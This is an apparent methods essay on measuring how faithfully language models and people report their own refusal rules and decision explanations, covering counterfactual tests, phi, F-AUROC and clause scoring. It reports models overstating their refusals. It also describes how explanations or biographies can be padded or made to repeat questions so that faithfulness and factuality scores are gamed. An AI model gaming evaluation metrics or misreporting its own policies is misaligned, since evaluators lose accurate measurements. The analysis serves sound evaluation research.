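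Asking a model whether it would refuse individual requests keeps the wording of its rule out of the measurement. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked models whether they would refuse a request, then presented the same request in a new conversation. Prediction accuracy ranged from 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These figures don't show that the models in Mittal's audit could predict their own refusals better than their scores suggest, because Gondil tested different models and used many clearly safe requests, for which responses were easy to predict. Accuracy also depended on the definition of refusal, with GPT-5.2's falling from 88.9% to 56.8% when only full refusals counted.

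But Gondil's results suggest that models can overstate how often they refuse even when they don't have to write a rule. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted refusal 60 times and compliance only three times. The absolute policies in Mittal's audit may therefore reflect a similar tendency, not just the way the questions were worded.

### The longest answer and the shortest

Mittal asked each set of questions three times and kept the longest answer that wasn't an error. This favours answers with more conditions. Suppose 30% of a model's answers include an exception, and those answers are always longer than the rest. If the three answers are independent, the one kept will include an exception 66% of the time. The actual effect was probably much smaller, because Mittal used a setting that makes repeated answers nearly identical.

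Keeping the longest answer may also make models look more willing to describe their policies. If a model declined twice and gave a full policy once, only the full policy would be kept. Choosing an answer at random would avoid both problems, and scoring all three would also show how much the stated rule varied.

The fifth question produced a one-sentence version of each policy, but Mittal didn't score it separately. Comparing it with the longer answers for the same model and category could have shown how much the extra detail changed the predictions.

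A model's one-sentence policy doesn't always match its longer answers. In its longer answers on surveillance, GPT-4.1 wrote that it would give general educational information about privacy, security and the law, and might give more technical detail to someone with a professional security, legal or academic purpose. Its one-sentence policy ruled out methods for unauthorised surveillance "except when the request is for educational, legal, or professional security purposes". Read literally, this policy allows such methods for any educational purpose, but the longer answers leave unclear whether the technical detail would include them.

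However, the model wrote the short version after answering the other four questions, using a template with spaces for a condition, an exception and the effect of framing, so it isn't a natural short answer. In one absolute policy, DeepSeek filled the exception space with "no exception exists", which made the policy longer without adding a condition.

### Giving people the same questions

The audit had no human group, so it can't show whether people state more absolute refusal rules than models or keep to them better. Repeating it with people would be hard, because each person would have to answer 225 questions, five for each of 45 categories, and few people have a settled policy on most of those categories. A better test would use requests that people already deal with, such as lending money or covering a colleague's shift, and ask the models about them too.

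Answering the five questions would probably change people's rules. In an experiment by Baron and Leshner, people judged whether actions such as causing the extinction of a fish species were unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits". For half of the actions, some participants then tried to imagine a benefit that would justify each one. The share of absolute answers for those actions fell from 48% to 34%, while the share for the other half barely changed, from 46% to 47%. Mittal's third question, about when the model complies, could similarly lead people to add conditions they would not have mentioned otherwise. Researchers should therefore ask people and models for a rule in their own words before asking the five questions.

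People would also remember their answers, whereas the models in the audit began each test in a new conversation. Half of the participants could make their decisions before stating their rules, which would show whether stating a rule changed people's decisions.

The requests should come in pairs that differ only in whether they meet a stated condition. If someone's rule is "I don't lend money, except to family", a cousin and a neighbour might each ask for the same amount for the same reason.

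## Short and long explanations of the same decisions

Changing one detail at a time, as in the example of the cousin and the neighbour, can also show whether an explanation names what influenced a decision. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* to compare short and long explanations from language models. The expanded version, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, covers 75 models and appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The models explained single decisions rather than stating general rules, but the study deliberately varied the length of the explanations, so it can show how length alone affects a score.

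### Inserting one word

The researchers insert a word into a question. The model answers both versions and explains its answer to the altered one. The researchers then check whether the answer changed and whether the explanation contains the inserted word.

The questions come from three datasets. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence makes another definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. In ECQA, it answers common-sense questions with five options, and in ComVE, it picks which of two sentences violates common sense. For each dataset, Siegel and colleagues tested 20,000 insertions of an adjective before a noun or an adverb before a verb. They used five length settings with models trained to follow instructions. In four, they requested a "very concise", "concise", "comprehensive" or "very comprehensive" explanation, and in the fifth they didn't mention length.

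An inserted word is influential here if it changes the model's answer. The explanation can mention or omit the word whether or not it is influential, which gives four possible outcomes. These e-SNLI examples come from four different models.

| Sentence with the inserted word in capitals | Did the answer change? | Explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCKNEY children laugh | Yes | The text doesn't give the children's dialect or origin, so they may or may not be Cockney | Hit |
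| BEWILDERED people are sitting at tables | Yes | The text doesn't mention a wedding reception | Miss |
| A girl is JOVIALLY blowing a huge bubble | No | "Jovially" supports the idea that she is playing | False mention |
| A group of BLONDE children playing with props | No | Playing with props implies playing | Correct omission |

The hit rate is the share of influential words that the explanations mention. The false-mention rate is the share of the other inserted words that they mention. A longer explanation has room for more words of both kinds, so extra length can raise both rates.

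### Why repeating the question earned a perfect score

Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced this kind of test, the Counterfactual Test, in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). It uses only insertions that change the answer, and an explanation is unfaithful if it omits the inserted word. The test therefore measures the hit rate but does not count false mentions.

In an earlier paper, *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), Siegel and colleagues pointed out the flaw. A model that repeats the whole question as its explanation will always mention the inserted word, so it gets a perfect score without revealing which words mattered. Their later paper illustrates this with an extreme case, a model that picks its answers at random and repeats every question word for word. The test rates its explanations as perfectly faithful even though they have no connection with its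 decisions.

*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still uses the original test to compare explanations produced by different methods, including refinement by the model itself. If refining an explanation also makes it longer, the added length alone could improve the score.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defends leaving out insertions that don't change the answer, on the grounds that they provide no relevant information about faithfulness. That is too strong, because a reporter who mentions every inserted word doesn't tell the reader which ones mattered. But a mention of a word that didn't change the answer isn't always false, since the word may have been a second good reason for an answer the model would have given anyway.

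The same paper counts a question as unfaithful if the explanation misses an influential word in at least one altered version of the question. The result depends on how many versions contain influential words. If explanations mention the influential word 80% of the time and misses are independent, a question with one such version has a 20% chance of counting as unfaithful, and a question with five has a 67% chance.

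### The phi coefficient

Siegel and colleagues instead correlate mentions with influence. Their 2024 measure used the size of the shift in the model's answer probabilities, which the makers of commercial models don't always disclose. The newer version uses only whether the answer changed. It calculates the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, from whether the word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it.

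Let *h* be the hit rate, *f* the false-mention rate, and *k* the number of influential words divided by the number of other inserted words. Siegel and colleagues show that

φ = √k (h − f) / √[(kh + f)(k(1 − h) + 1 − f)].

Phi is 1 if the explanations mention all the influential words and no others. It is 0 if they mention influential words and other words at the same rate, so repeating the question no longer raises the score.

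In the first version of the study, with 62 models, the simpler measure accounted for 92% of the variation in the older correlation, while the original Counterfactual Test accounted for only 6%. Choosing between the hit rate and a correlation can therefore change which explanations look faithful.

However, phi depends on how many of the inserted words are influential, much as Cohen's kappa depended on the balance of the cards. Suppose a terse reporter has a hit rate of 0.40 and a false-mention rate of 0.05, and a wordy reporter has rates of 0.80 and 0.30. If 20 of 1,000 inserted words are influential, *k* is 20/980, or 1/49, and its square root is 1/7. For the terse reporter, the numerator of the formula is 0.35/7, or 0.05, and the denominator is 0.237, so phi is about 0.21.

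| Influential words out of 1,000 | Terse: hits | Terse: false mentions | Terse: phi | Wordy: hits | Wordy: false mentions | Wordy: phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 49 | 0.21 | 16 | 294 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 200 | 25 | 0.42 | 400 | 150 | 0.50 |

The terse reporter looks more faithful in the first test and less faithful in the second, although neither reporter's behavior changes between tests. When few words are influential, even a modest false-mention rate produces far more false mentions than hits. With these rates, the ranking reverses when about 26% of the inserted words are influential.

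### Concise explanations scored higher

Siegel and colleagues found the pattern in the first row with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. The model scored higher on both correlation measures when prompted for concise explanations than when prompted for comprehensive ones. The effect was strongest on ComVE, where only about 280 of the 20,000 insertions (1.4%) changed the model's answer.

At 1.4%, phi would be 0.18 for the imaginary terse reporter and 0.13 for the wordy one. Even if the wordy reporter mentioned every influential word, its phi would rise only to 0.18. The same ability could produce both sets of scores, so it is hard to read Qwen's result as evidence that the model describes its decisions better when it says less.

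The study also shows this effect in explanations modelled on human ones. Pretrained models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, were given ten examples with human explanations and produced explanations of about the same length. When these imitations were compared with the explanations of instruction-following models, the group with shorter explanations got the higher phi, and so looked more faithful, on both datasets. The shorter explanations were the imitations on e-SNLI and those of the instruction-following models on ECQA.

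On ECQA, people's explanations often go through the wrong options as well as the right one, while one person's entire explanation on e-SNLI is "a guy is someone". So whether people write more or less than models can depend on the task. The two rates also rose and fell with length. Imitating people lowered both rates on e-SNLI and ComVE and raised both on ECQA, as one would expect if the imitations differed mainly in how much they mentioned.

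Length could also affect comparisons that aren't meant to test it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applied a correlation measure to questions about images. On one dataset, explanations written after the answer averaged 0.303, compared with 0.200 for step-by-step reasoning written before it. On another, the averages were 0.264 and 0.129. Writing the explanation second may really help, since the model then has the answer it must explain. But step-by-step reasoning is often long, and mentioning more objects would lower the correlation if few of them affected the answer. Comparing the hit and false-mention rates for the two orders would help separate these two possibilities.

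The same length instruction can also produce explanations of very different lengths. When asked to be "very concise", Google's Gemma 2 9B wrote five words, "Playing with props implies playing", while Yi-34B-Chat wrote 47 words about a guitar player. Gemma had seen short human explanations first, which may account for some of the difference. Researchers should report the actual length of explanations as well as the length they requested.

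### Scoring a range of lengths

To avoid choosing one length, Siegel and colleagues proposed a score called F-AUROC. They plot a point for each length setting, with the false-mention rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. They add the points (0, 0), for a reporter that never mentions an inserted word, and (1, 1), for one that always does. They then enclose the points in the tightest boundary that never curves inward and measure the area beneath it. The area is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to influence and 1 if some setting produces every hit and no false mentions.

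If each imaginary reporter had only one way of explaining, F-AUROC would be 0.675 for the terse reporter and 0.75 for the wordy one. If the terse reporter could also reach the wordy one's rates when asked for more detail, its score would rise to 0.79. These figures are the same whether 20 or 500 of the words are influential, because the two rates don't depend on that number.

When comparing people and models, the most useful part of the method is asking each reporter for explanations of more than one length. A person who gives three words and a model that gives three sentences may know equally well what influenced them. If the person's longer explanations have the same rates of hits and false mentions as the model's, the original difference was in style. If the person adds more false mentions than the model for the same gain in hits, the model is better at identifying what influenced its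 decisions.

Siegel and colleagues used the plot to test whether training models to follow instructions improves their explanations, and found little clear evidence that it does for models of a given size. Length instructions let the instruction-trained models miss fewer words while making more false mentions, but their best combinations of the two were often no better than those of pretrained models. Larger models missed fewer words and also made fewer false mentions, so length alone can't explain their advantage.

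The tests also included a few commercial models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, because F-AUROC needs only the text of the answers. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may fall elsewhere on the plot.

The authors prove that padding can't raise F-AUROC above 0.5 in a large enough test if the mentions are unrelated to influence. A reporter who repeats every question gets the point (1, 1), and one who mentions a random half of the words gets a point near (0.5, 0.5). Both points lie on the diagonal, so neither adds any area.

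In a small test, chance can increase the area under the boundary. Suppose a reporter mentions inserted words at random half the time and only 20 of 1,000 words are influential. The average score would be about 0.52 with one length setting and about 0.57 with five, because points that land high by chance raise the boundary, while points that land low don't lower it. Comparisons of people and models should therefore use the same number of length settings and similar numbers of influential words for both.

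### What counting mentions misses

A computer program checks whether an explanation mentions the inserted word by searching for that word or another with the same stem. This takes little work and is consistent, but it can miss real mentions and count false ones. One model's answer changed when "shamefacedly" appeared before "eating", and its explanation was that eating in public doesn't imply "shamefacedness". A reader would count that as a mention, but the program probably doesn't, because standard stemming rules reduce the two words to different stems.

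In another case, a model kept its answer and pointed out that the text didn't describe a man running after an ambulance, let alone doing so "gleefully". The program counts this as a false mention, although the model didn't claim that the word made a difference. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to judge such cases, but early results suggested this could introduce other errors.

An explanation can also count as a hit when its reasoning is nonsense. One ECQA question is about what humans do, given that they have a long digestive tract. When the researchers put "anaemic" before "humans", a small Qwen model changed its answer from "excrete" to "eat meat", with the explanation that people with anaemia often have a longer digestive tract. This counts as a hit because the explanation mentions the word that changed the answer.

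That question also shows how odd some insertions are. The researchers kept only the 5% of altered sentences that a language model ranked as making the most sense, but inserting random adverbs and adjectives rarely produces something a person would write. The test also doesn't cover nouns, verbs or combinations of words. It can miss a reason that duplicates one already in the question, because adding a second sufficient reason won't change the answer.

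The everyday subject matter is a deeper problem. Almost anyone can see why inserting "heartwarming" into a sentence about music makes the sentence uncertain if the text doesn't describe the music that way. A capable model could give the same explanation by working out which words should matter, even if it had no access to what influenced its own answer. F-AUROC tracked accuracy on the questions more closely than the other measures, which Siegel and colleagues suggest may mean it is less noisy. It could also mean that models that are good at the task are good at guessing which words should matter.

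*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* objects more broadly that tests of this kind measure whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent, not how the model works inside. Checking stated rules against decisions has the same limit, as the "zyrpluk" example showed.

In *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, Zahedzadeh and Bahrak study whether a shorter explanation can still justify the correct answer. An explanation could do so and still omit the word that changed the model's decision, so the best length for justifying an answer may differ from the best length for reporting its causes.

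### From explanations to rules

The two rates also apply to stated rules if features of the items replace the inserted words. A feature is influential if changing it alone can change the reporter's decision. An influential feature named in the rule is a hit, and any other feature named in the rule is a false mention.

Hit rates and false-mention rates distinguish the two misreporters from the card example, whose violation rates and kappas were identical. Suppose each card now has eight features. One reporter sorts by four of them but says only "red", so its hit rate is 25% and it makes no false mentions. The other sorts by colour alone but names the same four features. Its hit rate is 100%, but its false-mention rate is 43%, because it names three of the seven features that had no influence.

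A rule can name the right features and still be unfaithful. Someone who puts all the red cards in but states the rule as "the red ones stay out" has a perfect hit rate and violates the stated rule on every card. The rates are most useful alongside the violation rate, because they show what kind of mistake caused the violations.

A single rule also gives less data than a set of explanations. Siegel and colleagues got a new explanation for each altered question, but someone who states one rule for a whole pile mentions or omits each feature only once. With eight features, one reporter gives eight data points, so a study would need many reporters or many different sorting tasks.

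*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* comes closer to testing rules by measuring whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's decisions on related inputs. In tests of 18 models, explanations did improve these predictions. An explanation that only repeats the question should help little if the observer has already seen the question, but an imprecise one could still help an observer who fills in the gaps sensibly.

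### Testing people the same way

Siegel and colleagues did not test people. The human explanations in their datasets came with the original questions, before anyone inserted a word, so those explanations have no hit or false-mention rates. To get those rates, researchers would have to show people altered questions and collect new explanations.

People would probably notice if the same question came back with one extra word. Researchers could put the two versions in separate sessions, mixed with other questions, but people also change their answers for no particular reason. Siegel and colleagues largely avoided such changes in models by having each model always choose its most likely next word.

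Even a little inconsistency would distort people's scores. Suppose 20 of 1,000 insertions change people's answers, and people also change their minds on 10% of the other 980. The researchers would see 118 changed answers, 98 of them unrelated to the inserted word. The terse reporter's hit rate would appear to be about 11% instead of 40%. People could look much less faithful than models just because they are less consistent.

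One solution is to show half the participants the original version and the other half the altered version. The difference between the groups' answers estimates how much the inserted word influences people in general, and the second group's explanations show how often people mention it. This design can't reveal whether a particular person knows what influenced them. To test that, researchers would have to repeat some questions unchanged and measure how often each person's answer shifts anyway.

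Researchers should also insert more words that are likely to change the answer. Estimating a hit rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 96 independent changed answers. In ComVE, where 1.4% of insertions changed the answer, that would require nearly 7,000 insertions. If half of the insertions changed the answer, it would require only about 190. The extra influential words would not by themselves favour either group on F-AUROC, though they would change phi.

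People and models should explain their answers after giving them, and both should receive the same length instructions, whether general requests or word limits. Each person should give a concise explanation for some questions and a comprehensive one for others, with the length assigned at random for each question. Asking for both on the same question would let people reuse the first explanation when writing the second.

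Researchers could test for self-knowledge by showing a second person each altered question and the first person's answer, then asking them to explain that answer at the same length. Morris and colleagues used informed observers in a similar way. For models, a different model could be the observer. If the observers' explanations have the same hit and false-mention rates as the reporters' own, the reporters may just be saying what anyone would expect to matter.

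## Scoring a rule clause by clause

A long rule can give decisions more ways to conflict with it, so researchers can score its clauses separately. The coder splits the rule into clauses and marks which clauses each test item exercises. Each clause gets a score based only on the items that exercise it, and the researcher averages these scores by clause and by rule.

An item exercises a clause if reversing the answer on that clause would change the verdict. Under the rule "red", all 16 cards exercise the only clause. Under "red, round, large and plain-bordered", most cards exercise no clause because they fail at least two. For example, the rule would still exclude a small blue square if any one answer were reversed.

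| Cards | Number | Clauses exercised under "red" | Clauses exercised under the long rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large red circle, plain border | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Fail one clause of the long rule | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Fail two or more | 11 | 1 | 0 |

One pass through the pile therefore tests "red" 16 times but each clause of the long rule only twice, once on the member and once on a near-miss, a card that fails only that clause. A clause that no item tests should get no score. For example, according to Mittal, the SORRY-Bench prompts never triggered the exceptions in the refusal policies, so those exceptions should go unscored.

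### Finding the clause that failed

A decision is only "in" or "out", so it doesn't show which clause the reporter got wrong. If the reporter judges the large red circle with a plain border "out", any of the four clauses could be responsible. Counting that violation against all four gives each clause a violation rate of 11.4% (the average of 18.5% on the member and 4.3% on the near-miss), although the reporter gets only 5% of clauses wrong.

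Near-misses are more informative, because letting one in points to a single clause. The 4.3% is a little below 5% because a slip on another clause sometimes keeps the card out. To correct for this, let *m* be the share of members the reporter puts in, and *n* the share of near-misses for one clause that the reporter puts in. The slip rate for that clause is

s = n / (n + m).

This works because *n* is *s* times the chance of getting the other three clauses right, and *m* is (1 − *s*) times the same chance, so the other clauses cancel out. For the cards, 0.043 / (0.043 + 0.815) gives 5%. The formula assumes that slips are independent and that the reporter mistakes small cards for large as often as large for small. Estimating a 5% slip rate to within 2 percentage points takes nearly 500 showings of each near-miss, so researchers would probably have to pool results from many people.

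Comparing members with near-misses also separates slips from misreports. The table includes the two misreporters from the card example, who make no sorting mistakes. Under "red", every blue card is a near-miss.

| Stated rule | Rule used | Members kept out | Near-misses let in |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | "Red" | 5% | 5% |
| Long rule | Long rule | 18.5% | 4.3% |
| "Red" | Long rule | 87.5% | 0% |
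| Long rule | "Red" | 0% | 75% |

Omitting a clause excludes members, and inventing one admits near-misses. The 75% in the last row is the average of 0% for colour and 100% for each of the other three clauses, so the clause scores also show which clauses the reporter invented.

Averaging by clause and averaging by rule can give different answers. Suppose a reporter states a one-clause rule with a 10% slip rate and a nine-clause rule with a 2% slip rate on each clause. The average by clause is 2.8%, because the long rule supplies nine of the ten clauses, and the average by rule is 6%. Researchers should report both, since if a group writes a few very long rules, those rules will determine its average by clause.

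### When taking the fourth root works

The long rule's 81.5% came from raising the success rate per clause to the fourth power. If a study reports only an overall violation rate, a reader might therefore try to recover the rate per clause by taking the fourth root of the overall success rate.

Taking the fourth root works on members, since the fourth root of 0.815 is 0.95, which gives the true slip rate of 5%. But the violation rate over all 16 cards is 2.3%, and the fourth root of 0.977 is 0.994, which gives a slip rate of about 0.6%.

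The second answer is wrong because taking the root assumes that any slip changes the decision, which is true only for members. Most slips on the other 15 cards don't change it, so the calculation counts them as clauses applied correctly.

| Rule | Cards | Success rate | Root | Estimated slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long "and" rule | Members only | 81.5% | Fourth | 5.0% |
| Long "and" rule | Half members | 90.1% | Fourth | 2.6% |
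| Long "and" rule | All equally frequent | 97.7% | Fourth | 0.6% |
| Long "or" rule | Non-members only | 81.5% | Fourth | 5.0% |
| "Red or round, but not both" | Any | 90.5% | Square | 4.9% |

The last estimate is slightly low because two slips on the same card cancel out.

The root can mislead even on members. If the reporter's attention lapses on 5% of cards and all four clauses fail together, the fourth root gives a slip rate of 1.3%, although each clause fails 5% of the time. Three perfect clauses and one that fails 18.5% of the time would give the same estimated slip rate as four clauses that each fail 5% of the time. A reporter who sorts by colour but states the long rule puts every member in, so the estimated slip rate is zero even though three of the four clauses are made up. The root corrects for slips only when the researcher already has reason to think the reporter follows the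 stated rule, and checking that requires near-misses.

### Padding a rule with trivial clauses

A still simpler score is the number of broken clauses divided by the total number of clauses, but a reporter can improve it without changing any decision or verdict. Suppose the stated rule is "red and round" and the reporter ignores shape. One of the two clauses is broken, or 50%. The reporter then adds six clauses that no card in the pile can break: the card has a border, the border is plain or dotted, the card shows a shape, the shape is large or small, the shape is red or blue, and the shape isn't a triangle. Now one clause in eight is broken, or 12.5%.

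*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* defines a score as gameable to a given level if a model can reach that level with explanations that have no statistical connection to what influenced its answers. By this definition, the share of broken clauses is about as gameable as a score can be, because a reporter whose only substantive clause is invented can bring the share as close to zero as it likes by adding trivial clauses.

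Padding has already distorted scores for factual accuracy. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits biographies written by language models into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The score is the percentage of these facts that Wikipedia supports, with every fact weighted equally. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts each and scored 58%.

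*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a model can raise this score. Biographies from Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored 54.0%. After the researchers trained the model to write obvious things about each person, its biographies scored 83.0%. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% after the same training.

Jiang and colleagues then filtered the claims before scoring them, dropping any claim that another claim already implies and giving little or no weight to claims that would be true of almost anyone, such as "is a person". With the filter, scores fell to 36.2% for the padded Mistral biographies and to under 1% for the GPT-2 ones, but only to 49.6% for the ordinary Mistral biographies. The filter also lowered the score for ordinary answers to medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%, so some honest writing also gets part of its score from easy claims. For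 rule reports, it makes sense to publish the scores before and after removing padding.

### Removing inert clauses and finding the shortest equivalent rule

All six clauses added to "red and round" are inert. For rules joined by "and", a clause is inert if no card fails only that clause, so a coder can look for clauses without near-misses. For other rules, the coder can delete a clause and see whether any verdict changes.

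The coder should check each clause against every card that could appear, not just the ones in the test. If the test had no dotted borders, "plain-bordered" would look inert, even though it is a real claim that the researcher failed to test. The coder should also delete one clause at a time. In "round and not square", each clause is inert while the other remains, but deleting both would remove shape from the rule.

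Deleting conditions can't remove every kind of repetition. The rule "red and round, or red and large" mentions colour twice, and deleting either mention changes a verdict. But the rule gives the same verdicts as "red, and either round or large", which has three conditions instead of four. Reducing both the human's rule and the model's rule to their shortest equivalents removes this difference too.

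*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Jacob Feldman, 2000) measures how complex a rule is by its Boolean complexity, the number of conditions in the shortest formula that gives the same verdicts, counting a condition each time it appears. Chater's commentary on the study, *The logic of human learning*, gives the example of "(a and b) or (a and not b)", which has four conditions as written but a complexity of one, because it means the same as "a".

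Reducing a rule to its shortest formula can make it longer than its wording suggests. "Red or round, but not both" names only two features, but its shortest formula using "and", "or" and "not" is "red and not round, or round and not red", which has a complexity of four.

Feldman's experiments suggest that the number left after reduction reflects more than wording. People learned to recognise invented species of amoeba that differed in features such as the size and shading of their nuclei, and they made more mistakes on rules with higher Boolean complexity. Across 41 types of rule, about half of the variation in performance was explained by complexity together with whether the examples or the non-examples were in the minority. The experiments tested learning from examples, so they don't show that people state or follow complex rules less faithfully, but they are a reason not to treat a difference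 that remains after reduction as mere verbosity.

Reduction can also expose rules that don't distinguish between scenes. In Bramley and colleagues' Zendo study, about 20% of the rules from a random rule generator were true of every scene, like "all cones are red or not red", and another 15% were true of none. A coder who counted conditions without reducing the rules would credit these empty ones with content, although the generator's rules are not reports from people or language models.

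Finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable in general, and Feldman used approximate methods such as factoring. This is a minor problem with four two-valued features, because a program can try formulas from shortest to longest. Rules about relations between objects are harder to shorten. Researchers should at least use the same program for both groups and check that each reduced rule classifies cases the same way as the original.

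Vague wording is a more serious obstacle. If someone's rule is "large, and not too small", the second clause is inert on cards that come in two sizes, but it might matter on cards of many sizes, depending on where "large" begins. One option is to delete a vague clause only if it is inert under every plausible translation. But a clause such as "if it looks right" has no translation that a coder could test. It should count as undecided, not inert, because the reporter may be using it to decide every case. People's rules may therefore keep more of their surplus wording after reduction than models' rules do, because the coder can't prove that it is surplus.

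### How the splitting method changes the score

Coders first have to decide what counts as a clause. "A large red circle" could be one condition or three. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that an existing method turned one statement about a museum into four overlapping claims, from "Longwood House is a place" to a claim that it is among the best Napoleonic museums in the world. If a coder splits "a large red circle" into "a circle", "a red circle" and "a large red circle", a single error about colour makes two of the three clauses wrong.

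The method used to split a text can greatly change the results. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of splitting the same claims, using the same small model to check the pieces against retrieved evidence. On one set of claims, accuracy ranged from 0.241 to 0.799 depending on the method, even though people had already broken these claims down into single facts.

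Lu and colleagues count a claim as true only if every piece of it passes, so extra pieces give the checker more chances to reject a true claim. If a checker wrongly rejects 10% of true pieces, a true claim in two pieces passes 81% of the time and one in eight pieces passes 43% of the time. These mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because a method that aimed to split single facts even further scored 0.755, while the standard method it was based on scored 0.559. Lu and colleagues found that the claim size that worked best varied by checker.

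Other studies found smaller effects. In *DnDScore* (2024), removing duplicates left an average of 19 to 25 claims per text under every splitting method, and most scores changed by less than two percent. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that two different models split sentences into similarly worded claims. The splitting instructions may matter more than the model, but these studies don't test that directly.

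In comparisons of people and models, a splitting error matters most if it affects short and long rules differently, and recent work suggests at least two ways this could happen. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) reports that forcing every claim into a fixed frame of six slots breaks short claims into underspecified fragments, which a flexible list of facts avoids. A form with set spaces for colour, shape, size and border could do the same to "the red ones". *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) found that models split a response noticeably worse in a single pass than one sentence at a time, which might affect a paragraph-long rule but would not affect a one-sentence rule.

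Coders may also need the question to interpret very short rules. "Red" isn't a claim until the coder knows that the question was which cards go in. *TriQua* (2026) sensibly lets the splitter use the question to form a fact only when the answer is a phrase too short to form one by itself. Without that limit, the splitter might add clauses from the question that the reporter never stated.

When a rule is split into clauses, the coder needs to check that the split preserves its logic, which is often unnecessary for factual claims. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) objects that a flat list of yes-or-no checks loses the order and grouping of an answer. Losing the grouping of a rule can change its verdicts, because "red and round" and "red or round" contain the same two conditions. *DecMetrics* (2025) tests whether the pieces of a claim, when merged, still support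 the original. A coder could similarly recombine a rule's clauses and check that the result gives the same verdicts as the original rule. Two coders should also split a sample of rules independently, and if their splits lead to different conclusions about people and models, the researcher should report both.

### How many clauses are enough

Scoring clauses one at a time creates a new incentive to say as little as possible. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has this weakness, since a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts. Song and colleagues therefore use F1@K, which also rewards coverage. If *S* is the number of supported claims in an answer and *C* is the total number of claims, precision *P* is *S*/*C*, and recall *R* is *S*/*K* up to a maximum of 1. *K* is the number of supported claims that counts as enough. The score is

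F1@K = 2PR / (P + R),

or 0 if no claim is supported.

Suppose one reporter says "red", which is true of the decisions, and another states four clauses, three of which hold. With *K* set at 4, the short rule has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.25, so it scores 0.40, while the long rule scores 0.75. With *K* set at 1, the short rule scores 1 and the long rule scores 0.86.

The ranking therefore depends on *K*, which Song and colleagues set at the median number of claims across all the models' answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses a median, but *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls *K* a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the number of supported claims instead. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) adds that *K* doesn't show which facts are missing. In a study of people and models, a median would be worse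 than arbitrary, because if models wrote most of the rules, everyone would be held to the typical length of a model's rule.

A list of reference facts makes *K* unnecessary. *MAD-Fact* (2025) builds one by pooling the answers of several strong models and giving more weight to facts that more of them mention. That may work for biographies, where everyone describes the same person, but two reporters can sort the same cards by different rules. A pooled list would reward a reporter for stating the popular rule even if their own decisions followed another. *Beyond Precision* (2026) takes its reference facts from source material and weights them by importance. For a rule report, the equivalent source is the reporter's own decisions.

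A rule has enough clauses when adding another would not make it fit the reporter's decisions better. For a reporter who uses all four conditions and makes no mistakes, "everything goes in" has 15 violations. Adding "red" reduces them to 7, "round" to 3, "large" to 1 and "plain-bordered" to 0, so four clauses are enough. For a reporter who sorts only by colour, "red" already has no violations and adding "round" would create four, so one clause is enough, however many clauses other people or models give.

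Weighting each clause by the number of violations it removes would be a mistake, because that number depends on the order of the clauses. In this example, "red" comes first and removes eight violations, and "plain-bordered" removes one. In the opposite order, the figures would be reversed. The fit of the whole rule is therefore a safer measure of coverage.

Real reporters sometimes make mistakes, so the violations will rarely reach zero. As with rules patched by exceptions, the researcher should test any further clause on cards the reporter hasn't yet sorted. A rule can also have enough clauses but still be too vague to score. If someone sorts only by colour, for example, "the reddish ones, mostly" has the one clause it needs but doesn't say exactly which cards count.

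## Matching the length of reports or adjusting for it

Researchers who score whole rules instead of single clauses still have to decide how to handle length. They can ask people and models for reports of the same length, supply a form that fixes the length, or correct for length in the analysis. Whether each option is fair depends on why the lengths differ.

### Is length a habit or part of the answer?

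Models may write long rules because their training rewarded long answers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites work by Singhal and colleagues on chat models trained with human preferences, in which a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement this training usually brings. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that language models also favoured length when ranking answers to medical questions. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after accounting for the question, the judge, the answer's author and its position. If models add clauses because of this training, the clauses carry no information about how the models decide, and a fair comparison should remove their effect. But this evidence comes from chat answers, and nobody has shown that the same training explains long rule reports.

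A reporter may also write more because they used more conditions. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris and colleagues fitted models to people's choices and found that about half of those choosing between homes seem to have used a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing between films. "I took the bigger one" could therefore be a complete report from someone who considered only size, but a poor one from someone who used several attributes.

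Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that LLM judges prefer longer answers mostly because they contain more information. Three copies of GPT-4's answer pasted together did worse with the judge than a single copy, while answers with more detail did better. If this is right, removing the effect of length also removes some of the effect of content.

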